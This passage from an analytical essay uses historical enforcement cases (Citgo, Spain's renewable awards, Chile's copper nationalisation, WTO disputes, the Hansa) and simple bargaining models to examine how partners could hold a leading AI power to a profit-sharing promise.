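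The sale also needs a licence from the US Treasury, which enforces American sanctions on Venezuela. In January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took control of the country's oil revenue. Blum (2026), in *Paul Singer’s Elliott positioned to win Venezuela’s forced sale of Citgo Petroleum*, still expected the sale to go through. A month later the sale was frozen. According to BIC Magazine's *Citgo struggles with long term direction for sale*, the Treasury, Commerce and Energy Departments supported the sale, but the State Department was one of the main obstacles. Venezuela's interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, and the opposition had both asked Washington to keep Citgo under Venezuelan ownership to help pay for reconstruction.

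The Treasury also controls what others can do with Citgo. In September it stopped Rodríguez from replacing the company's board, which the opposition had appointed (Mason, 2026, *Venezuela*). A separate Treasury order, most recently extended to 18 December, prevents holders of defaulted PDVSA bonds from seizing the Citgo shares pledged to them (Farnetano, 2026, *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*). These bondholders compete with the companies that hold awards. In October an appeals court rejected Venezuela's attempt to void the bonds, which are worth nearly $3 billion (Law360, *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds*).

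Venezuela and the losing bidders have appealed against the sale order. In October the judges seemed unconvinced that an appearance of bias had tainted the order, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*. On 30 November Gold Reserve, a mining company that was once the front-runner in the auction, asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding. Citgo's profits had recovered, and *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (Mann, 2026) reports that Gold Reserve cited a bid of $12.13 billion, more than twice Amber's.

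Ten years after its award, Crystallex has won nearly every important legal argument but is still waiting for the sale. The courts ruled that creditors could take the shares, but any buyer needs the American government's permission, and that government's interests changed when it began to manage Venezuela's recovery. A partner that tried to seize an AI leader's property abroad would likewise depend on the government of the country where the property lay, which might value good relations with the leader more than the partner's claim.

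ConocoPhillips has a second source of pressure. President Trump wants companies to invest $100 billion in Venezuela, and ConocoPhillips has made recovering its money a key condition for going back. It has this ordinary leverage because Venezuela still needs oil companies.

### Spain's renewable-energy awards

Spain promised high, guaranteed prices for electricity from wind and solar plants, then cut them after the financial crisis, once investors had built the plants. This was a clear case of an obsolescing bargain in a rich country. Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review* (2026) counts more than 50 resulting claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, of which Spain had lost 27.

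Estimates of how many awards Spain has left unpaid range from 15 to 27. The highest comes from the investors, who in October 2026 put the debt at about €1.75 billion, plus €595 million in extra financial and legal costs, according to Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026). By those figures, if Spain does pay, resisting will have added about a third to its bill.

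Spain has a legal argument for not paying as well as a motive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that investors from one member state cannot use the treaty's arbitration against another. In 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one of the awards would be an illegal subsidy and told Spain not to pay it. Lavranos (2026), in *Spain’s and the EU’s hypocrisy on upholding international law*, objects that Spain and the EU defend international law elsewhere while ignoring it here. But whatever Spain's government wants, judges have ordered it to pay and the Commission has told it not to.

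Courts outside the EU have mostly sided with the investors. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in early 2026 that Spain could not use immunity to block registration of an ICSID award. In October Spain lost in Singapore over a €291 million award to the energy company NextEra. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal, and El Español's *EEUU embarga a España* (2026) describes that refusal as opening the way for investors to seize Spanish property in the US. Four more American judgments against Spain followed, bringing the total to 13, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026). Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU* (2026) put the enforceable debt at about €935 million. Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases* reports that Spain is still fighting in the American courts, now with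 points that the Trump administration raised.

Spain does better in courts inside the EU. In October 2026 a Belgian court sided with Spain against Blasket, an American firm that has taken over several investors' awards, and Spain recovered €75.7 million, according to Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026). Investors can win judgments in Washington, London and Singapore, but they have little hope of reaching Spanish property in Spain or neighbouring countries.

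Spain's first payment was $32 million to Blasket, on an award from 2021. The Global Legal Post's *Investors using media to pressurise states into paying $83bn* reports Thorndon's view that Blasket was paid first because it combined publicity with aggressive enforcement. That may be right, but the payment is less than 2% of what the investors say they are owed.

Delay weakens an award as a deterrent even when the state eventually pays. Suppose a leader breaks its promise, a tribunal orders it to pay 1,200 plus 3% annual interest, and the partner collects about 1,610 ten years later. If the leader's annual discount factor is 0.9, the award deters it about as much as an immediate fine of 560. The deterrent would be even weaker for a leader whose wealth was doubling every few years.

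Another difficulty arises if the leader is the United States, because holders of awards against other states, including Spain and Venezuela, have relied heavily on American courts to enforce them. A partner owed a share of American AI profits would have to ask those courts to enforce its claim against their own government, or look for American government property to seize in a country willing to offend Washington.

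### Gunboats, aid and loans

Before investment treaties, a foreign investor's best hope was its own government. In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports over unpaid debts and damage to their citizens' property. Within about two months Venezuela agreed to hand over 30% of the customs revenue from its two main ports. In 1904 an international tribunal ruled that the three powers should be paid before creditor countries that had not used force.

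A treaty signed at The Hague in 1907 restricted the use of force to collect contract debts, but made an exception if the debtor refused arbitration or ignored the award. Creditor states could therefore openly back early arbitration with the threat of force. The UN Charter withdrew that permission in 1945, and creditor states turned to economic pressure. From 1962, American law required the president to cut off aid to countries that took American property without compensation, and the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka under this law in 1963.

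Chile faced more of this pressure than most countries. President Salvador Allende's government nationalised the American-owned copper mines in July 1971. A month later, before Chile had decided how much compensation to pay, the US Export-Import Bank put off $21 million in loans and guarantees for three Boeing jets for Chile's airline. The collection *Chile* cites a State Department official who told the *New York Times* that the decision was "basically political" and came from the White House. In January 1972 President Nixon announced that countries that did not pay the compensation required by the Hull rule would get no new bilateral aid and no American support for loans from international development banks. Two months later Congress required the American representative at the Inter-American Development Bank to vote against loans to such countries.

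It is harder to say how much of Chile's loss of credit came from the copper dispute. The World Bank made no new loans to Allende's government, but its president, Robert McNamara, blamed Chile's economic management and pointed out that the bank had lent to other countries with nationalisation disputes. Chile had also stopped paying most of its foreign debts in November 1971. The International Monetary Fund still lent Chile $39.5 million in 1971 and $42.8 million in 1972, and the United States did not object. The Export-Import Bank's decision is the clearest case of political pressure, because it came while Chile was still paying its debts.

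The pressure did not make Allende pay the companies. The military government that overthrew him in 1973 settled with them the next year, and lenders treated it better. *Chile* reports that soon after the coup, the Inter-American Development Bank's staff submitted a plan for a hydroelectric loan so hurriedly that senior managers had to delay it for an overhaul.

Treaties were supposed to keep investors' home governments out of these disputes, but the ICSID Convention allows those governments to intervene if a state ignores an award. Argentina left several awards unpaid, and in 2012 President Obama suspended the trade preferences that let many Argentine goods into the United States duty-free, citing two unpaid awards to American companies. In October 2013 Argentina settled with the holders of five awards for about $500 million in bonds, less than it owed. Argentina also wanted new foreign loans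 at the time, so the trade sanctions were probably not its only reason for settling.

In these cases the investor's home state was much stronger than the host, or the host needed credit that the home state could help block. A partner that is itself a state has no larger government to take up its claim.

### When nobody can coerce the loser

By 2025, foreign investors had brought roughly two dozen treaty claims against the United States, and it had not lost any. We therefore can't tell from this record whether the United States would pay if it lost. The record could have an innocent explanation, since American courts usually treat foreigners well and most countries with an American investment treaty have few investors in the United States. Canada was the main exception, and a Canadian company brought the case that came closest to succeeding.

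In 1995 the Loewen Group, a chain of funeral homes, lost a commercial dispute in Mississippi over deals worth a few million dollars. The other side's lawyers appealed to the jury's dislike of foreigners, and the jury awarded $500 million. To appeal without having its assets seized, Loewen had to post a $625 million bond. It instead settled for $175 million and then claimed compensation under NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico.

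In 2003 the tribunal called the trial a disgrace and found that the judge had not given Loewen a fair hearing, but it dismissed the claim. Loewen had gone bankrupt and reorganised as an American company, and the tribunal held that a claimant had to remain foreign until the case was decided. It also held that Loewen had not shown it had to settle rather than take its case to the US Supreme Court.

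Abner Mikva, the arbitrator appointed by the United States in Loewen, later recalled that Justice Department officials had told him before the case that if the United States lost, it could lose NAFTA. He said he had resented the pressure. Loewen shows how a powerful respondent can put pressure on arbitrators by threatening to leave the system, without threatening to ignore their ruling. Arbitrators may prefer a narrow loss for one investor to the collapse of the treaty. The case does not prove that tribunals favour the United States, since two other arbitrators joined the unanimous decision in its favour, and the legal grounds were arguable, although many lawyers criticised them.

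The United States later left much of NAFTA's arbitration system. Under the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020, American investors could no longer take Canada to arbitration, nor Canadian investors the United States, except during a three-year transition for older investments. When President Biden cancelled the Keystone XL oil pipeline in 2021, its Canadian owner claimed $15 billion. A tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 because the cancellation came after NAFTA had ended. A survival clause like the one that protected Rockhopper might have saved the claim.

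Nicaragua won a much larger case but collected nothing. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting the contra rebels and mining Nicaragua's harbours, and that it owed compensation. Nicaragua had asked for an initial award of at least $370 million. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings and ended its general consent to the court's jurisdiction. That year Congress approved another $100 million for the rebels. The UN Security Council can act when a state ignores an ICJ judgment, but the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. The General Assembly then passed a non-binding one by 94 votes to 3. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which was receiving American aid, dropped the case.

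China responded similarly to the South China Sea award. The Philippines brought the case in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. In 2016 the tribunal found that China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea's resources had no legal basis and that China had violated Philippine rights. China, which had refused to take part, declared the award null and void. It kept its artificial islands, and its ships have since used water cannon against Philippine boats.

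The Philippines' new president, Rodrigo Duterte, chose not to press the award and visited Beijing three months later, returning with promises of $24 billion in loans and investment. China then let Filipino fishermen back into waters around Scarborough Shoal, from which it had excluded them. It might have done this even without the award, to reward Duterte's friendliness. An injured party that needs the stronger side's money has good reason to trade a legal victory for a partial settlement, and the stronger side can expect it to do so.

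### Rulings that changed American policy

The United States has given way after some trade rulings. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The EU, Japan and others complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose appeal judges ruled against the United States in November 2003. The EU had prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American exports, choosing products from states important to Bush's re-election, such as Florida oranges. In December, days before the EU's tariffs would have started, Bush withdrew his own more than a year early, saying they had achieved their purpose.

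The WTO cannot force a country to comply, but it can authorise the winner of a dispute to retaliate up to a fixed amount. This makes its rulings a useful test, because the same powerful respondent has lost to opponents with very different leverage.

| Dispute | Pressure behind the ruling | American response |
|---|---|---|
| Steel tariffs (EU and others, 2003) | EU tariffs on $2.2 billion of exports about to start | Lifted its tariffs |
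| Cotton subsidies (Brazil, 2010) | Up to $829 million of retaliation in one year | Paid Brazil $147 million a year, then $300 million to settle |
| Online gambling (Antigua, 2007) | $21 million of retaliation a year | Kept its restrictions and reached no settlement |
| Steel tariffs (China, Norway and others, 2022) | No new retaliation, since the United States blocked the ruling by appealing to a court with no judges | Kept its tariffs, and raised them in 2025 |

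The cotton dispute is the closest analogue to a sharing promise. Brazil had permission to suspend American patents and copyrights as well as raise tariffs, which worried companies that had nothing to do with cotton. The United States found it cheaper to pay Brazil every year than to change its farm programme or accept the retaliation. In the model's terms, the payment was smaller than Brazil's leverage. Antigua, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, won its case just as clearly. It also had permission to suspend copyrights but never did so, and losing its whole market would have made little difference to the United States.

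Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of leverage. In 2003 American manufacturers that used steel were also lobbying against the tariffs, and in 2022 the government treated its steel tariffs as a matter of national security that no trade court should judge. Still, American compliance tracked the winner's ability to retaliate much more closely than the strength of the legal case.

### Why a strong state might still comply

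Lawyers tend to cite reputation first when explaining why states pay awards. A state that ignores them should find it harder to attract investors or sign treaties. Yet Spain has headed the list of non-payers without changing course, and dozens of countries signed investment treaties with the United States in the dozen years after it defied the ICJ over Nicaragua. Those countries apparently did not see its conduct in a war as much evidence of how it would treat their companies. If a state's reputation in one area has little effect on its reputation in others, an AI leader could break a sharing promise without losing its good name in trade or finance.

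Reciprocity gives a state a more specific reason to obey, because it may want other governments to pay awards won by its own companies. The United States has far more investors abroad than claims against it, so it gains when the system works. Spain's companies also rely on investor protection treaties, and its oil company Repsol got $5 billion in bonds from Argentina in 2014 after bringing claims over a seized subsidiary. This has not persuaded Spain to pay the awards against it. To put pressure on Spain, other countries would have to threaten Spanish companies over what Spain owes American or Japanese investors, and few have any reason to.

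A government that would defy a foreign court may still obey its own. Congress has told American courts to treat ICSID awards like judgments of a US state court. But in 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had violated the treaty rights of Mexicans on death row, and the US Supreme Court held that this ruling did not bind Texas unless Congress passed a law. Texas executed one of the prisoners in 2008.

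A government that loses in court can also have its legislature change the law. British forces destroyed Burmah Oil's installations in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. Britain's highest court ruled in 1964 that the government owed the company compensation, and the next year Parliament passed a retroactive law cancelling the debt. Burmah Oil was a British company suing in British courts, which is as favourable a position as a partner could hope for.

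Fear of retaliation best explains the trade cases, but it is also the motive that a country leading in AI would lose most quickly. Concern for reputation and reciprocity would fade too. Domestic law is the exception, because a government that overtakes other countries does not automatically escape its own courts. A partner therefore has good reason to ask the leading country to write the promise into its own law, with courts that can order payment and citizens who would lose something if the government ignored those courts. This protection would be only as strong as the courts, and AI could also strengthen a government against its own judges and voters.

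### A finding that others can act on

A tribunal whose members both sides agreed to in advance can still rule publicly that the strongest party broke its promise. After a breach, the leader will probably deny it. It may say that the payment was not due, that its profits were lower than they looked, or that the partner failed to deliver. Other countries cannot see the contract or the accounts, and may find it convenient to believe the leader.

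Suppose a leader owes 30 a year to each of ten partners. Only one of them, a chipmaker, has any leverage, and its withdrawal would cost the leader 400 a year. If each partner protects only itself, the leader pays the chipmaker and cheats the other nine. If the chipmaker would withdraw over a breach against any of the ten, the leader does better by paying them all. Cheating would save it at most 300 a year. The loss of 400 a year would start a year later, which at a discount factor of 0.9 makes it equivalent to losing 360 a year from the start. But the chipmaker has to know when a breach has happened, and other countries that might support it have to agree that it has. A ruling gives them all the same answer on the same day. Game theorists call this kind of shared reference a focal point, meaning something that lets people coordinate because each expects the others to go by it.

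The South China Sea award has worked partly in this way. More than twenty governments have called on China to respect it, and in 2020 the United States adopted much of its reasoning as official policy. Under Duterte's successor, the Philippines has used the award to gather support, and in 2023 it gave American forces access to four more bases. These moves have put more pressure on China, but it still defies the award, and rivalry with China would have led to some of them anyway. WTO rulings serve the same purpose more precisely because they set how much retaliation is legitimate, which makes the losing state less likely to treat retaliation as an attack.

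A tribunal for sharing promises would need to be quick, because a leader may pull further ahead while the case continues. The Philippines waited three and a half years for its award against China, and Rockhopper is starting again after more than ten. The tribunal would also need access to the leader's accounts, and the power to rule against a leader that withheld them. It would have to be able to rule in the leader's absence, too. The South China Sea tribunal could do this because China had consented to such cases when it joined the convention. A leader is most likely to agree to these terms at the beginning, while it still needs what its partners have.

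## Making a breach injure many parties at once

Other countries can learn from a ruling that a leader has broken its promise, but the ruling gives them no reason to act. An investor can create that reason in advance by arranging its deal so that a breach also costs lenders, customers and governments money. The American mining company Kennecott tried this in Chile in the 1960s. Anaconda, the other big American copper company there, did much less. Both lost their mines in the 1971 nationalisation.

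### How Kennecott tied others to its mine

*Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (Moran, 1973) analysed how the two companies protected themselves. A blog history, *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (2011), gives more detail on the terms of Kennecott's deal. Robert Haldeman, who ran Kennecott's Chilean operations, had thought since the mid-1950s that Chile would eventually nationalise El Teniente, the world's largest underground copper mine. The mine needed an expensive expansion, and Kennecott did not want to risk its own money on it.

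Eduardo Frei, who became president in 1964, wanted the state to buy into the mines. Kennecott surprised his negotiators by offering 51% of El Teniente, and Chile completed the purchase in 1967 for $80 million. In return, Kennecott got a contract to run the mine for at least ten years and a tax cut from over 80% to 44%. The two sides also raised the mine's book value (its value in the company's accounts) from $69 million to $286 million.

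Kennecott lent the $80 million back to the new joint company and insured the loan with the US government against expropriation. The US Export-Import Bank lent more for the expansion ($110 million according to the blog, $81 million according to *Chile*, a CIA memorandum of May 1971). Chile guaranteed both loans under New York State law. Kennecott also signed long-term contracts to sell the mine's future copper in Europe and Asia, then sold the right to collect the payments to a group of European banks for $30 million and a Japanese group for $15 million. Both groups would get their money back only if the mine kept delivering. Haldeman said the aim was that nobody could expropriate Kennecott "without upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

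Anaconda depended on Chile far more than Kennecott did. Its Chilean mines produced 67% of its earnings in the mid-1960s, while El Teniente produced 13% of Kennecott's. In 1967 Anaconda refused to sell any share of its two main mines, Chuquicamata and El Salvador, and it paid for about half of a $300 million expansion itself. Two years later, under threat of immediate expropriation, it agreed to sell 51% of them for $175 million in Chilean government notes. Anaconda had borrowed $145 million from the Export-Import Bank and commercial banks, so lenders had an interest in its mines too, but it mostly lacked insurance.

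### What each company recovered

Allende's government nationalised the mines by amending the constitution, which cancelled the earlier contracts. According to Edwards (2025) in *Expropriation Without Compensation*, it then calculated compensation by taking book value, ignoring the 1967 revaluation of El Teniente, and subtracting any profits since 1955 above 12% of book value a year. Kennecott's profits in 1969 alone were 205% of El Teniente's old book value. The "excessive" profits totalled $410 million, although the company said its total profits over those years were only $253 million.

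| | Kennecott | Anaconda |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in Chile, 1945–1965 | $53 million | $347 million |
| Undisputed US government insurance, 1971 | About $85 million | $22.5 million |
| Result of Allende's formula | Owed Chile $310 million | Owed Chile $78 million on its two main mines |
| Settlement in 1974 | $68 million of $276 million claimed | $253 million of $325 million claimed |

The 1974 settlements, which make Anaconda look like the winner, leave out Kennecott's loan. Chile suspended a loan payment due in December 1971, saying the company had misspent some of the money. Kennecott sued in New York, where a court froze $5 million in bank accounts and the local property of Chile's copper company, airline and central bank, among others. According to Bonnefoy's *Las reservadas negociaciones de los gobiernos de Allende y Nixon* (2013), Allende then decided that only part of the loan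 had been misspent, Chile paid part of what it owed, and the court lifted the freeze. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Kennecott's chairman telling American officials that Chile had decided to pay only after the company sued. He had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports his claim.

Moran puts the loan with interest at $93 million or more, more than the book value of Kennecott's entire Chilean business before the deal. The company also took about $115 million in profits out of Chile between 1964 and 1970. Much of the loan money came from the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), the US government's insurer. By October 1973, OPIC had paid Kennecott more than $60 million and Anaconda $12 million, according to Time's *Nationalization*.

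With the loan added to the settlement, Kennecott recovered about $161 million, or 44% of the $365 million it said it had lost. Anaconda recovered $253 million, which probably included what Chile still owed it for the 1969 sale, or 55% of the $462 million it estimated it had lost. Anaconda still did somewhat better by this measure, though it waited longer and took three-quarters of the money in notes that ran until 1984. Kennecott's advantage was that it had put so little of its own money into the expansion.

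The strategy failed as a deterrent. Moran reports that people in Santiago had expected the next president to be a Christian Democrat or a conservative, whom a little foreign pressure might sway. Nobody foresaw a mass movement for nationalisation, and Congress approved the amendment unanimously.

Chile also found that it could injure Kennecott without injuring most of the others. Copper output in 1971 was 13% higher than in the companies' best year, so customers still got their copper. To protect Chile's credit, Allende promised to honour the mines' debts of more than $350 million to the Export-Import Bank and to American, European and Japanese lenders. Lenders who expected repayment had little reason to fight for Kennecott's shares.

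The insured loan is the best evidence for the strategy. In May 1971 the CIA memorandum predicted that Chile would probably honour the loan, largely because of the insurance, and would almost certainly break important parts of its contract with Anaconda. But the memorandum also describes Anaconda as having the largest stake and the worst public image of the American companies, which would have hurt it under any contract. The 1974 settlements came from a military government that wanted foreign loans, so they tell us little about what Allende would have paid. With only two companies to compare, we can credit the strategy with protecting the loan, but with little more.

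### Governments as insurers

Political-risk insurance pays an investor if a host state takes its investment. OPIC then takes over the investor's claim against the host. Eduardo Novoa, the lawyer who designed Chile's nationalisation, pointed out that this turned a dispute with a private company into one with the US government. That government backing is a large part of what an investor pays for. Multinational Monitor (1978), an advocacy magazine, objected that the insurance set the government against poor countries' plans for their own development.

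The US government's investment insurer, OPIC, had insured about $110 million of the copper companies' investments in Chile, and the telephone company ITT was seeking nearly as much for its own expropriated business. GAO's *Examination of Financial Statements of the Overseas Private Investment Corporation* (1976) shows that claims already filed, mostly for losses in Chile, could have cost OPIC up to $344 million, while its insurance reserve held $176 million. An AI leader that broke its promises to many partners in the same year could exhaust an insurer even faster, because the shares it owed would have grown with its profits.

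Insurance also moves some of the argument from the host to the insurer. In 1972, OPIC rejected Anaconda's claims for $154 million. Part of the cover had been on standby, so Anaconda could activate it later, and the two sides disagreed about whether it was active when the expropriation happened. In 1975, four years after Anaconda lost its mines, the arbitrators held OPIC liable but left the amount open (*Anaconda Company and Chile Copper Company-Overseas Private Investment Corporation*). Dow Jones News Service's *ITT Settles Chile Claims With OPIC* reports that ITT also had to win an arbitration before OPIC settled.

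Revere, an American metals company with a plant in Jamaica, did worse. Multinational Monitor reports that Revere had invested $97.6 million and that arbitrators awarded it $1.1 million, largely because the plant had never made a profit and had little prospect of recovering the investment. A partner would have as much trouble proving the value of its share of future AI profits to an insurer as to a tribunal.

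Public insurers have nevertheless been good at recovering money from host governments, and OPIC later reported recovering most of what it had paid out. In 2000 the World Bank's insurer, MIGA, paid its first claim, $15 million to Enron over a power project that Indonesia had stopped, and Indonesia agreed to reimburse it. The collection *Chile* records that Chile's military government agreed to repay OPIC $7.8 million around the time it arranged a $95 million loan from the International Monetary Fund. These governments needed credit from the insurers' owners. A partner's government could similarly insure the partner against a breach by an AI leader. The partner would at least get some money, but the insurer would have trouble collecting from a leader that wanted nothing from it.

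### Why merchants needed a guild

Chile could pay off some parties and cheat others because nothing bound those parties to one another. Medieval merchants faced the same problem. A ruler who had attracted foreign traders with a promise of protection could rob them or let his subjects do it. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued that merchant guilds existed partly to prevent this, and Greif's *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* sets out the model and the history.

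Suppose a city collects 20x − 0.1x² a year in taxes when x merchants visit, and spends half of that on protecting them. With 100 merchants, it collects 1,000 and keeps 500. The market is full at 100 merchants, so losing one would reduce taxes by only 0.1.

If the city fails to protect one of the 100, it saves 5, but he never comes back. Losing him costs the city 0.05 a year after expenses, or less than 0.5 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, so it gains by cheating him. It gains even if two friends leave with him, because it then loses only about 4.

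If all 100 merchants would leave over a breach against any one of them, the city does better by protecting them all. Withdrawing protection would save the city at most 500 a year, but from the next year it would lose 1,000 a year in taxes. This is the condition δL ≥ s from the earlier model, with L = 1,000 and s = 500.

A boycott is hard to sustain because once most merchants have left, each one who returns is valuable to the city. The first to return would bring in almost 20 a year in taxes, so the city has good reason to treat him well, and he can safely go back. With these numbers, the city could credibly protect 94 merchants during a boycott, each relying only on his own threat to leave, and still collect 996 of its usual 1,000. Greif calls this a paradox because the ruler makes his promises to some merchants more believable by abusing others.

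A guild could stop its members from breaking a boycott because membership was worth money at home. Many guilds had a monopoly on retail trade in their own town, and a member who disobeyed could lose his share of it.

In 1280 the German merchants in Bruges and most other foreign traders moved their business to a nearby town, and within two years Bruges agreed to treat them better. It kept its word to the Italians and Spaniards, who were well organised, but not to the Germans, whose office in Bruges had no power over merchants back in Germany. In 1284 several German towns embargoed Norway, and when Bremen refused to join, they shut its merchants out of every German trading office abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges on their own and won.

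By 1358 the German towns had formed a league, the Hansa. They boycotted Bruges again, and the penalty for breaking the boycott was permanent exclusion from the league. Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne, a member, and to Kampen, a non-member. Kampen accepted but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, doubt that guilds needed to punish their members. They note that guilds usually imposed a boycott only after a city had refused to compensate the merchants it had wronged. In their version of the model, merchants stay away until the city pays, and each has his own reason to do so, provided the guild can limit its membership. They also show that the weakness of a single merchant's boycott depends on how the model counts the cost of protection. Under other reasonable assumptions,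 a lone boycott can be enough.

Their point about compensation fits what happened to the Genoese in Tabriz, in Persia. Genoa imposed an embargo after the city's ruler confiscated its merchants' goods in 1340. Four years later he promised to compensate them and treat them well in future. The merchants hurried back, and he let them be robbed again and many of them killed. On discipline, though, the evidence supports Greif. The Germans failed to hold Bruges to its word until they could punish their own members, although their towns had also grown by then.

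### Shared nationality and shared supply chains

Modern investors rarely belong to a guild, but those from the same country share a government. Rachel Wellhausen (2015), in *The Shield of Nationality*, argues that investors from one country tend to react together when a host government breaks a contract with any of them, by lobbying through the same embassy or holding back new money. A host with investors from many countries can replace the money one group withdraws with money from another. She found that governments with a wider mix of investor nationalities broke contracts more often.

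Kennecott had done the opposite by recruiting supporters on three continents. Her finding suggests that this made those supporters easier to separate, and Chile did try to keep the European and Japanese lenders apart from the American companies. An injured party gets more help from allies who will lose money with it than from allies who only have the same kind of contract.

*Under One Roof* (Johns and Wellhausen 2016) found that hosts are more likely to respect the property of firms with more links to others in the local economy. If a host seizes a factory, the firms that supply it lose a customer and the firms that buy from it lose a source of parts, so both have a reason to defend it, whatever their nationality. Well-connected firms may also be larger or more useful to the government, and those effects are hard to separate from the effect of the links. El Teniente's copper gave its buyers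 less reason to defend Kennecott, because the mine could keep supplying them after Kennecott lost it.

### Several partners facing one AI leader

Suppose an AI leader owes 60 a year to each of five partners, 300 in total. The partners supply similar things, so the leader can mostly make up for losing one, but not for losing all five. The table shows what happens, with δ at 0.9, if the leader stops paying some partners and only those partners withdraw.

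| Partners the leader stops paying | Saves each year | Loses each year from next year (L) | δL | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 27 | Yes |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 72 | Yes |
| 3 | 180 | 190 | 171 | Yes, just |
| 4 | 240 | 350 | 315 | No |
| 5 | 300 | 500 | 450 | No |

Although no partner can protect its 60 alone, the five can protect the whole 300 if all of them would withdraw over a breach against any one.

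The leader could try to split the partners by stopping payments to two and raising the other three from 60 to 70 a year each. This would save it a net 90 a year, and it would lose the equivalent of only 72 when those two withdraw. The three can trust the offer because losing a third partner would then cost the leader another 110 a year. To defend the two who were cheated, each of the three would have to give up a reliable 70 a year.

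A coalition could follow the Hansa and penalise defection. To deter it in this example, the coalition would have to make a partner that stayed with the leader lose more than 70 a year elsewhere, perhaps by excluding it from the other members' markets. Countries that trade heavily with each other or depend on each other for defence could make that threat, but a group formed only to sell to the leader probably could not.

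The partners could also insist that the leader pay the 300 into a common fund, which divides it equally among them. If the leader withheld 120, every partner would receive 36 instead of 60, so none could ignore the breach. The leader could still offer private bribes, so the partners would have to disclose their other dealings with it. Mutual insurance, in which the partners compensate anyone the leader cheats, would spread the loss similarly.

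A leader cannot easily cheat one partner and keep the others when their contributions depend on each other. If a chipmaker cannot keep its factories running without another partner's equipment, a leader that cheats the equipment maker loses both. A leader that foresees this will prefer suppliers who can replace each other, and may pay to develop a second source while relations are still good.

A coalition that can discipline its members could also abuse its power. According to von der Fehr and Harbord, the economic historians Roberta Dessi and Sheilagh Ogilvie think guilds mainly helped merchants and rulers restrict trade and share the profits at everyone else's expense. An AI leader and five well-organised partners might likewise find it profitable to keep other countries out.

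None of these arrangements gives the partners leverage if the leader needs nothing from any of them. The coalition may weaken before that point even if no partner defects. If the leader learned to do without two of the five, and losing the other three would cost it only 190 a year, the joint threat would be worth 171, too little to protect payments of 300. The remaining three could still protect payments of up to 57 each, but only by dropping the two that the leader no longer needed.

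## Keeping the stronger party in need of the weaker

A threat to withdraw protects a partner only while the leader needs what the partner supplies. Host governments came to need foreign mining companies less as they learned the business, but investors in some other industries kept their terms or improved them. Researchers have tested what protected those investors, and a partner in an AI deal could try to copy those protections.

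### Bargains that decay slowly

*Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) compared 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Kobrin judged each bargain by the American parent's ownership share, because many host governments pressed foreign companies to share ownership with local partners. Bargaining power explained the results well, but manufacturing bargains did not have the built-in tendency to shift toward the host that earlier studies had found in mining and oil. Hosts could gain power where the technology was mature and the factory had few links to the company's operations elsewhere. Where the technology kept changing and companies spread production across many countries, the bargain shifted toward the host very slowly, and the company could even gain power.

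Changing technology protects a company because the host country may learn to run this year's production line without learning to design the next one. Kobrin cites figures for 1982, when American multinationals spent about $37.6 billion on research for the parent companies and $260 million on research for their subsidiaries in developing countries.

Control of export markets also protects a company. If a factory makes gearboxes that only the parent's assembly plants abroad will buy, a government that seizes the factory has nobody to sell the gearboxes to. The same companies often have both protections, because industries that spend heavily on research, such as computers, also tend to spread their production across countries.

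Kobrin notes that even in oil, companies won back some power when production moved into deep water and old fields needed more advanced methods. A company is also safer if its project needs new capital in stages, as Imperial Oil's tar sands project did.

Kobrin compared subsidiaries across countries rather than following each one over time. *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory* (Vachani, 1995) tracked individual foreign manufacturers in India and found that their bargains decayed over the fifteen years after the government restricted foreign ownership. American companies kept a smaller share of their original stakes than British and other European companies did. Some factors that explain how much a company owns at a given moment had a weaker or different effect on how much it kept. Kobrin's comparison may therefore partly reflect which companies had strong positions when they entered.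 However, Vachani studied only India, where the law was unusually strict.

### A host that cannot run the business as well

Opp (2008), in *Expropriation Risk and Technology*, used a setup similar to Thomas and Worrall's, in which the company never returns after a seizure. In Opp's version, the host can then run the business itself, though less efficiently.

Suppose the company invests 90 each year and produces 200, for a profit of 110, and the host's discount factor is 0.9. If the host could earn 40 a year alone, a seizure would bring it 200 now plus later profits worth 360 today, a total of 560. Receiving 56 a year forever is worth the same to the host. To prevent a seizure, the company must therefore pay the host at least 56 a year, and it can keep up to 54.

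| Host's yearly profit if it runs the business alone | Smallest yearly share that prevents a seizure | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 90 |
| 40 | 56 | 54 |
| 80 | 92 | 18 |
| 100 | 110 | 0 |

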